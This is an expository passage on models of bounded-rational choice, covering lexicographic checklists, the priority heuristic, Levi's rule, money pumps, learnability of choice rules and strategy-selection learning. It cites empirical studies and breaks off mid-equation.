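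Mandler and colleagues turn the rows into utilities by giving the properties weights of 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. Each weight is twice the sum of all later weights, so later properties cannot outweigh an earlier one. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would fail for an endless list, because a car with only the first property would tie with one that had every property except the first.

The reverse also works for a ranking of finitely many alternatives. Let 8 be the best of eight alternatives and 1 the worst. Three properties reproduce the ranking:

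- being one of 8, 7, 6 and 5
- being one of 8, 7, 4 and 3
- being one of 8, 6, 4 and 2

The first property removes 3 from a menu of 6, 5 and 3. Neither 6 nor 5 has the second property, so both stay. The third removes 5 and leaves 6.

When the options are real numbers, the properties can be "at least z" for every fraction z. There is a fraction between any two different numbers, so an agent who wants the largest number can choose from any finite menu in finitely many steps. On an infinite menu he may keep getting closer without ever finishing, which is one reason Mandler and colleagues call the two models only *nearly* equivalent.

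A shopper whose checklist always finishes has a utility function. He therefore cannot have lexicographic preferences over a continuum, since Debreu showed that no utility function can represent them. His choices can still match those of a textbook consumer who trades one good off against another, even though he never seems to make a trade-off.

Shortlisting resembles a checklist but can produce cycles, which a checklist cannot. A checklist uses properties that don't depend on the other options, such as whether a car is Italian. The tenant's price criterion does depend on them, because flat C costs at least 100 more than another flat only if A is on the menu. If she instead preferred flats under a fixed limit of 1,000 and then took the largest, she would be using a checklist and her cycle would disappear.

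The utility in this result only orders the alternatives, so it need not be an *expected* utility. For example, a gambler could use a checklist that starts with "cannot lose money". The checklist would give every gamble a utility, but his choices would violate independence, because mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble that could lose money makes both fail the first test.

### The priority heuristic

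Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, propose a rule designed for gambles. For two gambles that each have two possible gains, it works as follows:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain in either gamble, take the gamble with the higher minimum. The tenth is rounded to the nearest of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the smaller chance of its minimum.
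3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

In a choice between an 80% chance of 4,000 and a certain 3,000, the rule first compares the minimum gains, which are 0 and 3,000. They differ by more than a tenth of the largest gain (400, which the rule rounds to 500), so the rule stops at this step and picks the certain 3,000. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, 80% of participants made the same choice.

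Mixing each option with a 75% chance of nothing leaves a 20% chance of 4,000 against a 25% chance of 3,000. The minimum gain is 0 in both, and the probabilities of getting 0, 80% and 75%, are too close to decide the choice. The rule therefore picks the gamble with the 4,000 prize, as did 65% of people.

No expected utility maximiser makes both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that u(3,000) is more than 0.8 × u(4,000), and the second implies that it is less than that. The heuristic violates independence much as the tenant did with the coin, because mixing in a third option shrinks or removes the differences that decided the first choice.

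Brandstätter and colleagues tested the rule on 260 problems from four earlier studies, and it predicted the majority's choice in 87% of them. *Cumulative prospect theory*, which modifies expected utility by distorting probabilities and treating gains and losses differently, predicted 77% using parameter values from other sets of problems. When the researchers fitted its parameters to the same choices, the theory matched between 87% and 99% of them, depending on the set. Fitting is easier than predicting, but this shows that the theory's lower score came partly from using parameters from other problems.

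They also measured how long 121 students took to decide. For gambles with two outcomes, the median time was about 9% longer when the rule required three comparisons than when it required one.

The rule does badly when one gamble is obviously better. For example, it picks an 86% chance of 19 over a 74% chance of 88, because the first gamble's chance of paying nothing is 12 percentage points lower. Most people chose the second. In another 450 problems, prospect theory and similar models predicted choices better than the rule did once one gamble's expected value was more than about twice the other's. Brandstätter and colleagues therefore propose their rule only for difficult choices.

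### Do people stop at one reason?

Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, looked for people whose choices no such rule could produce. In one test, he offered 238 students these two pairs, among others:

| Pair | Risky gamble | Safe gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 10% chance of $98, otherwise $20 |
| Second | 99% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 10% chance of $22, otherwise $20 |

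The minimum gains differ by $20 in both pairs, so someone who uses the priority heuristic chooses the safe gamble in each pair. Birnbaum asked students each question twice. In the first pair, 195 students chose the safe gamble both times, but in the second, 175 chose the risky gamble both times.

He compared the heuristic with a model in which people average the possible prizes and give extra weight to the lower ones. Across eight pairs, each shown twice, 96 students made all 16 choices that this model predicted, and four made all 16 that the heuristic predicted. However, in both pairs above, one option's expected value is more than twice the other's, so defenders of the heuristic can say these choices were too easy for it to apply.

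Another of his experiments is harder to dismiss. It used 242 students to test whether two changes can together reverse a choice that neither reverses alone.

| Risky gamble | Safe gamble | Took the safe gamble | Heuristic's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $50 | 11% | Risky |
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $50 | 33% | Safe |
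| 90% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $10 | 22% | Safe |
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $10 | 79% | Safe |

Compared with the first row, the second lowers the chance of winning $100, the third lowers the smaller prizes, and the fourth does both. The most common pattern, shown by 99 students, was to take the risky gamble in the first three rows and the safe one in the last. Birnbaum shows that no lexicographic semiorder produces this pattern, whatever its thresholds and the order of its criteria. Only eight students showed the pattern that the priority heuristic predicts.

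In the second row, the expected values are close ($55 and $50.50), so this choice should be difficult enough for the heuristic to apply. Yet two-thirds of the students chose the option that the heuristic predicts they would reject. This is strong evidence that most of them did not ignore the $100 prize after noticing the difference in probabilities.

*Do People Make Decisions Under Risk Based on Ignorance?* reports three studies that also examined decision times and how people searched for information, and both conflicted with the heuristic too. The heuristic is still a useful example of how a simple rule can reproduce well-known violations of expected utility but, judging by the individual data, it poorly describes how most people choose between gambles.

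### When the probabilities are uncertain

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a different rule in the 1970s, for agents who can't settle on one probability for each event. Such an agent has a set of probability assignments that she considers permissible. In a simplified form, Levi's rule has two stages:

1. Keep every option that has the highest expected utility under at least one permissible assignment. Levi calls these options *E-admissible*.
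2. Among them, choose the most secure one, for example the one with the best worst outcome.

Suppose one forecaster tells the walker that the probability of rain is 0.4 and another tells her it is 0.6, and she considers every probability between them permissible. She can also visit a waterfall that runs only when it rains.

| Option | Utility if it rains | Utility if dry | Expected utility at 0.4 | Expected utility at 0.6 |
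|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk with umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Walk without umbrella | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Visit waterfall | 12 | −1 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

If she doesn't know about the waterfall, both walks are E-admissible, because going without the umbrella is best at 0.4 and taking it is best at 0.6. She takes the umbrella because its worst outcome is better, at 5 rather than 0.

Once she learns about the waterfall, she rules out taking the umbrella, because at every probability from 0.4 to 0.6, either the waterfall or the walk without an umbrella has an expected utility above 5. Of these two, the walk has the better worst outcome (0 against −1), so she chooses it. Learning about the waterfall therefore makes her leave the umbrella at home, even though she doesn't visit the waterfall.

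Like the shortlisting tenant, she violates contraction consistency. No single probability of rain can explain both choices.

Levi gives up completeness. When different permissible probabilities favour different walks, the walker neither prefers one walk on the basis of expected utility nor is indifferent between them. She then decides by security. If she had only one permissible probability, the first stage would be ordinary expected utility maximisation, and the second would only break ties.

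A critic can say that she should average the forecasts to 0.5. Expected utility would then favour the waterfall, with 5.5 against 5 for either walk. But averaging treats two conflicting forecasts like a single reliable forecast of 0.5, and Levi thought a rational agent may refuse to average when she has no good reason to.

### Can a cyclic chooser be exploited?

The simple money pump, in which the tenant pays for three swaps and ends up in her original flat, assumes that she treats each offer as if it were the last. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards from the last one.

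Suppose she lives in A. The manipulator will offer to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, each for a small fee. She knows she would accept the last swap, because she prefers A to C. Accepting the second would therefore lead her back to A. She prefers B to A, so she will refuse it. The first swap is then a simple exchange of A for B, so she accepts it, paying one fee for a flat she prefers.

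However, foresight does not always protect her. In 2020, the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a pump that works on people who reason backwards. Here is how it applies to the tenant, who now lives in B:

1. She can pay a small fee to keep B for good, or go on.
2. If she goes on, she can take A, or go on again.
3. If she goes on again, she chooses between C and B.

At the last step she would take C, since she prefers it to B. At the second step she is therefore choosing between A and C, and would take A. At the first step she is choosing between A and B minus the fee, so she pays the fee. But if she had continued past the first two steps and then chosen B, she would have kept it without paying the fee.

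She could avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. From the full menu of three flats, she chooses B. If she treats the whole sequence as one choice from that menu, she will go on twice and keep B. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this kind of *resolute choice*. But at the last step she has to turn down C, although she would take it over B if she were offered only those two. A critic can ask in what sense she still has the cyclic preference.

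Violating independence can cost money too. Before the landlord's coin toss, the shortlisting tenant asks for C. If the coin lands heads, she has C for certain and now prefers A because it is 120 cheaper. She will pay a small fee to switch to A, although she could have asked for it for free before the toss.

Most landlords don't know their tenants' cut-offs, so these arguments give the tenant little reason to replace an easy rule that works well in the choices she faces. Few people seem to be vulnerable anyway. In *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, Birnbaum and Bahra found only one person out of 136 who violated transitivity in two related sets of choices between gambles.

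### Is learning a rule just maximising over policies?

A defender of expected utility can accept that people use simple rules and still claim that they maximise at a higher level. A *policy* assigns an act to every situation the agent may face. On this view, an agent who learns to use a rule is really choosing the policy π with the highest value of

Σ P(s) × U(π(s), s) − cost(π),

where s is a situation and the cost is the effort that the policy takes.

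This claim is informative only if there are limits on what may go into the formula. If an observer can choose the utilities after watching the agent, he can give a utility of 1 to the policy she followed and 0 to all others. Every possible agent then maximises expected utility, so the claim cannot be used to predict what an agent will do.

Expected utility maximisation can predict which rule a person will use if the observer measures the utilities, probabilities and effort separately. Suppose a letting agent can use a quick rule that finds the best flat 70% of the time and takes 1 unit of effort, or a slow rule that finds it 90% of the time and takes 5. If finding the best flat is worth v, his expected utility is 0.7v − 1 with the quick rule and 0.9v − 5 with the slow one. He should use the quick rule when v is below 20, switch to the slow rule when v rises above 20, and switch back if it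 falls below 20 again.

If he still uses the quick rule when v is 100, that counts against the claim, because the slow rule would earn him 16 more. A defender could say that the slow rule is also boring, and that avoiding the boredom is worth at least 16 to him. That may be true, but it needs evidence other than his failure to switch.

The claim also implies that an agent who maximises over policies should respond to reliable information about a rule's results, whether or not the results were his own. Reading that the slow rule worked for a thousand other agents in the same position should affect him more than one unlucky week of using it. Someone who repeats whatever worked last time would react more to the bad week. The two might still settle on the same rule in the long run, so we could not tell them apart by their final choices alone.

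Even if the claim is true of someone, it does not mean that each of her choices maximises expected utility. Shortlisting might be the best policy for a tenant who has little time and never meets a manipulator. Her choices would still form a cycle, and an observer would need to know that she shortlists to predict which flat she takes next.

A good fit to expected utility also does not show that a person calculates utilities. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* describes a rule in which a person finds the criterion on which two options vary most and picks the option that is better on it, without calculating how good either option is overall. Under many conditions, this rule makes the same predictions as models that include that calculation. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* cites a study by Cokely and Kelley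 in which people described their reasoning aloud. Those who chose the gamble with the higher expected value had rarely calculated it. They often made simple comparisons, such as noting that $900 is a lot more than $125.

### Choosing how to choose

If the agent really calculates which policy is best, she needs a procedure for doing so. She could compare every rule in every situation, try a few rules on a few cases, or ask a friend. If she must first calculate which of these procedures is best, she needs a procedure for that too, and if every choice of procedure requires an earlier one, she can never begin.

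She might stop when more thinking is no longer worth the time it takes. But working out what more thinking is worth also takes thinking, so she must decide how long to spend on that too, and so on up a hierarchy of decisions. The economist Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that such a hierarchy can have a *fixed point*, where considering further levels would not change the decision. This makes the idea of an optimal choice at every level coherent, but it does not explain how someone with limited time would find it.

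In practice, the regress stops because the agent does not choose every procedure she uses. She may follow a habit, copy someone else, or repeat what worked before. She can do any of these without first calculating which procedure is best, and she can still change the procedure if it works badly.

Defenders of expected utility can avoid the regress by saying that the agent only behaves *as if* she calculated. Habit or imitation might lead her to the policy a perfect calculator would have chosen. But the claim then no longer describes how she decides, and only accurate predictions of her behaviour can support it.

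The priority heuristic raises the same problem on a small scale, since someone who uses it only for difficult choices must first recognise a difficult choice. Brandstätter and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. People might estimate both expected values and use the heuristic if the larger is less than twice the smaller, but this would take much of the effort that the heuristic is supposed to save. Or they might glance at the prizes and probabilities and use the heuristic if no difference stands out. Glancing takes so little effort that they don't need to calculate whether it is worthwhile.

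## Can an observer recover the rule from the choices?

Suppose a letting agent records which flats a tenant chose from which menus. He could use the record to *test* a rule, by checking whether someone who shortlists could have made these choices. He could try to *identify* the parts of the rule, such as her two rationales and their order. Or he could *predict* what she will choose from menus she hasn't seen yet.

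The observer may succeed at one of these without the others. For example, he can perfectly predict the majority tenant's choices from flats A, B and C without being able to distinguish her from the tenant who looks only at the commute.

### How many choices does the observer need to see?

Computer scientists study prediction with a model called *probably approximately correct* learning, or PAC learning. The observer knows what kind of rule the agent uses. For example, he knows that she has a ranking, but not which one. He sees her answers to a random sample of questions and picks any rule of the right kind that fits them all. He then uses it to predict her answers to new questions drawn in the same way.

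The observer can't expect to be right every time, because some questions are so rare that they may never appear in his sample. The model therefore allows him to get a small share ε of new questions wrong. He could also draw an unrepresentative sample and get more than that share wrong, so the model allows this with a small probability δ. *On the learnability of majority rule* (Salant, 2007) defines a class of rules as PAC-learnable from t examples if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that fits the sample is wrong on at most a share ε of new questions. This must hold for every true rule in the class and every way of drawing the questions.

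The number of examples the observer needs depends on how flexible the class of rules is. A class *shatters* a set of questions if, for every possible combination of answers, some rule in the class gives those answers. The *VC dimension* of the class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of questions it shatters.

Suppose the agent ranks three flats, A, B and C, and the observer asks her to choose from pairs. Whatever she answers to "A or B?" and "B or C?", some ranking fits, so rankings shatter this set of two pairs. They don't shatter the set of all three pairs, because two of the eight combinations of answers are cycles, which no ranking fits. The VC dimension is therefore 2. For N flats it is N − 1, because any N pairs contain a closed loop, and answers that go round the loop in one direction form a cycle.

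*On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) describes the VC dimension as the largest sample size at which a theory is "never falsifiable". No pair of choices, one from A and B and one from B and C, could refute the claim that the tenant has a ranking. Neither choice helps predict the other, either, since a tenant who prefers A to B could still prefer B to C or C to B. The VC dimension therefore measures both how hard a theory is to test and how hard it is to use for prediction.

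If the VC dimension is d, the best learning method needs a number of examples proportional to

(1/ε) × (d + log(1/δ)),

a result that Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, take from earlier work. Halving the share of errors doubles the number of examples. Extra confidence is cheaper, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough.

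The guarantee fails if the new questions come from a different source than the sample. An observer who has only seen the commuter choose among flats A, B and C may predict those choices perfectly with the majority rule, then predict her choice incorrectly when flat D comes on the market. The guarantee also fails if her rule is not in the class the observer started with.

### Learning a ranking or a majority

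Kalai (2003), in *Learnability and rationality of choice*, proves that if an agent follows a single ranking of N alternatives, an observer can learn her choices from a number of examples proportional to N. The menus can now be any size, so each extra alternative roughly doubles the number of possible menus. Going from ten to 20 alternatives multiplies the number of menus by about a thousand, but the observer needs only about twice as many examples.

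Kalai also shows that no other class does better, as long as it treats the alternatives symmetrically. A class is symmetric if, for every choice function in it, it also contains every choice function we get by swapping the alternatives' names. So an observer who only wants to predict the agent's choices has a reason to hope that she has a single ranking, even if he doesn't care whether she is rational.

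At the other extreme, if he assumes she can switch freely between N − 1 rankings, as Kalai and colleagues do, every choice function fits. He then can't use her choice from one menu to predict her choice from another.

Salant studies majority rule, which lies between these extremes. He writes mainly about committees with three members, but points out that his results also apply to one person with three criteria. Suppose she chooses between pairs from five flats, numbered 1 to 5, and the observer has seen her choose from every pair except 1 and 5. She took the lower number every time. If she had a single ranking, he would know that she prefers 1 to 5. But she could also have these three rankings:

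- 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
- 5, 1, 2, 3, 4
- 2, 3, 4, 5, 1

A majority vote over these rankings gives all nine choices he has seen, but it puts 5 above 1. He may therefore have to see every pair to learn her choices exactly, and 20 flats make 190 pairs. If he could watch her compare flats by one criterion at a time, 19 well-chosen examples for each criterion, 57 in total, would be enough.

However, Salant proves that approximate prediction is much easier. With three criteria, the observer needs a number of random examples proportional to the number of alternatives, just as for a single ranking. In the example with five flats, he could assume the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and be wrong about at most one pair in ten. With more than three criteria, the number of examples he needs grows at least in proportion to the number of criteria.

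### Learning a lexicographic rule

Suppose the agent instead has n yes-or-no criteria and uses them lexicographically. The observer knows the criteria, but not their order or whether the agent prefers a yes or a no on each one. With nine criteria, there are 9! × 2⁹ possible rules, or about 186 million. Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, prove that the VC dimension of this class of rules is exactly n, so here it is only 9.

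The VC dimension of rules of this kind is at least n because the observer can ask about n pairs of flats, each pair differing only in its own feature, such as a balcony. Each answer reveals only whether the chooser likes that feature, and any combination of likes and dislikes is possible. The dimension is at most n because weighted sums can reproduce every such rule, and weighted sums of n criteria have a VC dimension of n.

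An observer therefore needs about as many examples of the tenant's choices to learn a lexicographic rule as to learn a weighted sum, even though the lexicographic rule may be much easier for her to use.

He also has to find a rule that fits. Here are four choices between flats, based on an example from Schmitt and Martignon, by a tenant who likes all three features:

| Choice | Flat rejected | Flat taken |
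|---|---|---|
| 1 | Garden | Lift |
| 2 | Lift | Balcony |
| 3 | Lift | Balcony, garden |
| 4 | Balcony | Balcony, lift, garden |

A well-known rule called *take-the-best* orders the criteria by *validity*, the share of correct predictions among the pairs where a criterion makes a prediction. Balcony is right in both pairs where the flats differ on it, garden in two out of three, and lift in two out of four. The resulting order of balcony, garden, lift gets the first choice wrong because garden then overrules lift.

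A *greedy* method does better. It picks the criterion that makes the fewest mistakes, removes the choices that this criterion decides, and repeats with the rest. Balcony comes first again and decides choices 2 and 3. In the two remaining choices, lift is right both times and garden only once, so lift comes second. The order balcony, lift, garden fits all four choices.

Schmitt and Martignon prove that the greedy method always finds an order without mistakes if there is one. If there isn't, perhaps because the tenant sometimes slips, the order it finds makes at most n times as many mistakes as the best order. Finding the best order is NP-complete, and no fast method can guarantee an order within a fixed multiple of the fewest mistakes unless there are fast methods for all NP-complete problems. With nine criteria, this hardly matters, since a computer can try all 362,880 orders. It matters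 more for long lists, where the observer may have enough data to learn the rule but not enough time to compute it.

### Learning how someone discounts the future

Chase and Prasad study choices between plans that pay different amounts over T periods. The agent multiplies each period's payoff by a weight, which is smaller for later periods, then adds up the results and takes the plan with the higher total.

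If the weights can fall in any way, the VC dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1, so the number of examples grows roughly in proportion to the number of periods. Economists usually assume something more specific:

- **Exponential discounting:** the weight of period t is δᵗ, where δ is now a number between 0 and 1 that describes the agent's patience.
- **Hyperbolic discounting:** the weight is 1/(1 + αt), so an extra day's delay matters more tomorrow than in a year's time.
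- **Quasi-hyperbolic discounting:** the first period has a weight of 1, and each later period has a weight of βδᵗ⁻¹.

Chase and Prasad show that the VC dimension for all three grows only logarithmically with T. With 1,025 periods, the VC dimension is between 1,024 and 1,026 for unrestricted weights, but between 10 and 13 for exponential discounting.

To see why, suppose the agent discounts exponentially and compares two plans. The difference between their totals has the same sign as a polynomial in δ of degree at most T − 1. Her choice can change only where this polynomial is zero, which happens for at most T − 1 values of δ. If the observer asks n questions, there are at most n(T − 1) such values in total, so as δ rises from 0 to 1, the agent can give at most n(T − 1) + 1 different combinations of answers. To shatter the n questions, she must be able to give all 2ⁿ combinations. Since 2ⁿ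 grows much faster with n than n(T − 1) + 1 does, n can't be much larger than the logarithm of T.

An observer who can choose his own questions does better still. He might ask an exponential discounter whether she would rather have 50 this year or 100 next year. If she waits, δ is above 0.5, and he can raise the offer for this year to 75. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so ten answers locate δ to within a thousandth, however many periods her plans cover.

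This speed comes from assuming a formula with only one or two unknown numbers. If the formula is wrong, he will still find the best-fitting values quickly, but they will not describe how she chooses.

### Twelve explanations for four choices

The tenant who shortlists by rent and then by size takes B over A, A over C, C over B, and B from all three flats. An observer who sees these choices has seen what she picks from every menu of these flats, but still can't identify her rationales. In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Özgür Akgün and Georgios Gerasimou list 12 pairs of rationales that produce this pattern.

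In all 12, A eliminates C in the first round, and C beats B in the second. The explanations differ in what else the rationales compare:

- In three of them, the first rationale compares nothing else. The second must then put B above A, but it can put A above C, put C above A, or leave those two uncompared.
- In the other nine, B also eliminates A in the first round. The second rationale never has to compare A with B or A with C, so it can treat each of these pairs in any of three ways.

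Only one of the 12 has two transitive rationales, and it is the true one, in which A eliminates C on rent and the second rationale ranks the flats C, B, A by size. An observer who assumes that people's rationales are transitive can therefore recover this tenant's rule completely, but the assumption won't always leave a single explanation.

He also has to consider that she may not be shortlisting at all. In models of *limited attention*, an agent has one ranking but considers only some of the alternatives on the menu, and takes the best of those. Without further restrictions, this would fit anything, because she might consider only the alternative she takes. Akgün and Gerasimou test two versions that add a restriction:

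- **Choice with limited attention:** if she overlooks an alternative, removing it from the menu doesn't change which alternatives she considers.
- **Overwhelming choice:** if she considers an alternative on a long menu, she also considers it on every shorter menu that contains it.

Choice with limited attention explains the tenant's choices in 11 ways. In one, she ranks the flats B, A, C, but overlooks B when the menu is only B and C. Overwhelming choice explains her choices in six ways. In one, she ranks the flats A, C, B, but takes B from the full menu because it is the only flat she considers.

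The two models imply different things about what is good for her. B is her favourite flat in nine of the 11 explanations that use choice with limited attention. It is never her favourite in the six that use overwhelming choice, and in three of those it is her least favourite. A friend who wanted to find her a flat would need to know which model was right, and he couldn't work that out from her choices.

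### Testing the models on knitters

Akgün and Gerasimou apply these models to two online experiments that Paola Manzini ran with members of a social network for knitters. In one, 277 people chose from every menu that can be formed from four knitted dresses. In the other, 336 people chose from 16 of the 26 menus that can be formed from five ponchos: every pair, every menu of four, and the full set. Everyone received a knitting pattern as a reward.

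A single ranking perfectly explained the choices of 195 people (70.4%) in the first experiment and 169 (50.3%) in the second. Akgün and Gerasimou then examined the remaining 82 and 167 people. They also simulated 10,000 people choosing at random from the same menus, to see how often each model would fit choices that follow no rule.

| Experiment | Model | Fits people | Fits random choices | Difference (points) | Ratio |
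|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresses | Shortlisting | 4.9% | 1.2% | 4 | 4.1 |
| Dresses | Choice with limited attention | 91.5% | 36.9% | 55 | 2.5 |
| Dresses | Overwhelming choice | 62.2% | 34.7% | 27 | 1.8 |
| Ponchos | Shortlisting | 9.6% | 0.3% | 9 | 31.9 |
| Ponchos | Choice with limited attention | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Ponchos | Overwhelming choice | 62.3% | 20.9% | 41 | 3.0 |

Choice with limited attention fits the most people both times, and shortlisting fits the fewest. But fitting people is weak evidence for a model that fits nearly any behaviour, so we should penalise models for being *permissive*. The last two columns do this in different ways, and a different model comes first in each.

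Subtracting the random share from the human share favours models that explain many people, so the difference is more useful to someone who wants a model for most of the population. One of the limited-attention models has the largest difference in both experiments. Dividing the human share by the random share favours models that random choices rarely fit, even if they explain few people. Shortlisting has the highest ratio in both experiments, although it fits only four of the 82 people who chose dresses. The ratio is more useful to someone who wants to be confident that a particular knitter really shortlists.

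Choice with limited attention explained the poncho choices of all 167 people, but it also explained those of all 10,000 simulated random choosers, so its perfect fit is weak evidence that people chose this way. The model restricts attention by relating what a person considers on a menu to what she considers when one overlooked alternative is removed. Nobody chose from menus of three ponchos, so nothing connected what a person considered on a menu of four with what she considered on a menu of two.

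Even when a model fits, it usually fits in many ways. For the dresses, choice with limited attention had an average of 1,932 explanations for each person it fitted. Akgün and Gerasimou reduce this number by keeping the explanations closest to ordinary maximisation. When two explanations have the same ranking, they discard one if the person never considers more alternatives in it than in the other and sometimes considers fewer. This leaves an average of eight. However, the method only compares explanations with the same ranking, so it rules out none of the rankings that fitted.

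Perhaps many of these people had one ranking and made a mistake. Akgün and Gerasimou count how many of a person's choices would have to change for a single ranking to fit, and discard any result that a random chooser could plausibly have achieved. About 68% of the 82 people who chose dresses pass this test with one change, and about 80% of the 167 who chose ponchos pass with one or two. All the perfect fits of shortlisting also pass, but none of the perfect fits of the limited-attention models do. When its rationales are transitive and at most one mistake is allowed, shortlisting also passes for about 65% of the people who chose ponchos.

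Akgün and Gerasimou doubt that one can say in general whether such people follow another procedure perfectly or a ranking imperfectly. For most of these knitters, a ranking with one or two mistakes seems the safer description, because it matches their choices more closely than chance would and usually identifies a single ranking.

### When choices are probabilities

So far, each agent has taken one alternative from each menu. Often the observer only knows what share of people took each alternative. In *A Random Rule Model*, Avner Seror tries to work out from such shares which rules people use. His data cover 9,831 pairs of gambles, with many choices from each pair, and his model contains twelve fixed rules:

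- Four compare one feature of the gambles: the lowest prize, the highest prize, the midpoint between them, or the most likely prize.
- Two go by the most striking difference between extreme prizes, or the second most striking.
- Two try to avoid regret, and two try to avoid disappointment.
- Two ignore the gambles and always take the one on the left or always the one on the right.

Each rule has a weight, which counts only if the rule picks a side. The predicted share of people who take the left gamble is

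P(left) = total weight of the rules that pick left / total weight of the rules that pick either side.

The weights depend on the menu. The weight of rule f is exp(αf + βf · z), where z lists twelve features of the pair, such as the gap between the two expected values. The rules have no adjustable parameters, so the observer only has to estimate the α's and β's.

An observer can recover the rule from the choices because a rule can pick the left option in one pair and the right option in another. Suppose there are only three rules: take the higher minimum, take the higher maximum, and always take the left. Suppose also that two pairs have the same features z, and therefore the same weights.

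1. In one pair, the left gamble has the higher minimum and the right one has the higher maximum. If 75% of people take the left gamble, the maximum rule must have the other 25% of the weight.
2. In the other pair, the left gamble has the higher maximum and the right one has the higher minimum. If 50% take the left gamble, the minimum rule must have 50% of the weight.
3. The remaining 25% belongs to the rule that always takes the left.

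If the minimum and maximum rules had picked the same side in every pair, the observer could have found only their combined weight. Seror proves that for twelve rules, the observer needs 11 independent equations of this kind from pairs with the same features. The observer then has to repeat this for enough values of z to see how the weights change.

In the actual data, hardly any two pairs have the same features. Seror therefore sorts similar pairs into 50 groups and treats the pairs in each group as if they had the same features. He needs 12 groups with enough independent equations and finds 41. This supports his claim that the data can identify the weights, but only approximately, because pairs in the same group still differ a little.

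### What the weights mean

Seror tests the model on pairs he did not use to estimate it. Its mean squared error is 0.0117, so its predictions typically miss the true share by about 11 percentage points. An expected utility model whose utility function is a neural network has an error of 0.0222, or about 15 points. The best published model in his comparison has an error of 0.0114. It uses neural networks to mix several utility functions and several ways of distorting probabilities.

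Twelve crude rules therefore predict almost as well as a much more flexible model. When Seror scrambles the data, the rules fit very little, while the flexible model still fits patterns in it. The rules also predict better than the flexible model on a separate set of gambles. A standard machine-learning method that uses summary statistics of the gambles predicts better than the rules, reaching 0.0096, but it doesn't explain how people choose.

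The weights are harder to interpret. The rules that always choose the left option or always choose the right have average weights of 28% and 26%, or 54% in total. Taken literally, these weights would mean that over half of the choices had nothing to do with the gambles. Among the other rules, the one that chooses by the most striking difference has the highest weight, at 9.4%.

That may be partly true, since people were answering many questions online for money. But these two rules also have a technical advantage, because they always choose opposite options. The model can move any prediction up or down by adjusting their weights, so they can absorb errors left by the other ten rules. Seror acknowledges this and finds that the patterns among the other rules persist when he removes these two, so those patterns are more trustworthy than the 54%.

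The data also cannot show that any individual switches between rules. Suppose 70% of people take the left gamble. Each person might have a 70% chance of using a rule that favours the left gamble and a 30% chance of using one that favours the right. The share would be the same if 70% of people always used the first rule and 30% always used the second.

An observer could tell whether people switch rules at random or each stick to one by asking each person twice. If everyone sticks to one rule, all of them will give the same answer both times, but only 58% will (0.7² + 0.3²) if everyone switches at random, giving one answer 70% of the time and the other 30%. Seror has no records that follow individuals, so he presents his results as facts about the population.

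Seror finds that the weights change with the menu. For example, when the trade-off between two gambles is more complex, the regret rules get less weight, while the inattentive rules and those based on striking differences get more. But weights can change with the menu even when a person uses the same procedure for easy and hard choices. Someone who follows the priority heuristic takes the gamble with the higher minimum when the minimums are far apart, and sometimes the one with the higher maximum when they are close. In Seror's model, she would appear to switch between two rules, although she carries out the same steps every time.

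## How can an agent learn which rule to use?

An agent with several decision procedures can avoid the regress of choosing how to choose by using procedures that have worked before. Several models of this kind of learning assume a fixed set of procedures and explain how experience changes the chance that the agent uses each one.

### Take-the-best and weighted adding

Psychologists usually test these models on problems that have a right answer. Suppose a letting agent has to predict which of two flats will find a tenant first. He knows whether each flat meets each of three criteria, and he knows each criterion's validity, which is the share of its predictions that are correct.

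| Criterion | Validity | Flat X | Flat Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near a station | 90% | Yes | No |
| Balcony | 75% | No | Yes |
| Lift | 70% | No | Yes |

*Take-the-best*, which the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996, is the lexicographic rule that uses the criteria in order of validity. With this rule, the letting agent picks X because it is near a station, and he ignores the balcony and the lift.

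*Weighted adding* is a compensatory rule. Using it, he adds up the validities of the criteria each flat meets and picks the flat with the higher total. X gets 0.90 and Y gets 0.75 + 0.70 = 1.45, so he picks Y.

Neither rule is always right. Suppose errors in the criteria are independent, and each flat is equally likely to go first before he looks at the criteria. The station favours X by 9 to 1. The balcony favours Y by 3 to 1 and the lift favours Y by 7 to 3, so together they favour Y by 7 to 1. Overall, X is ahead by 9 to 7, and take-the-best gives the better answer. But if the balcony and the lift each had a validity of 80%, together they would favour Y by 16 to 1, and weighted adding would give the better answer.

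Psychologists call a problem *noncompensatory* if the less valid criteria cannot outweigh the most valid one, and *compensatory* if they can. The letting agent should use take-the-best when most of the problems he faces are noncompensatory. He may not know whether they are, but he can still find out which rule works.

### Strategy selection learning

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed a model of how he might do this, called strategy selection learning. The agent has an *expectancy* for each procedure, which is a positive number that grows when the procedure pays off. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, gives the equations. Before the first trial, the expectancy of procedure i is

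q₁(i) = r × w × βᵢ,

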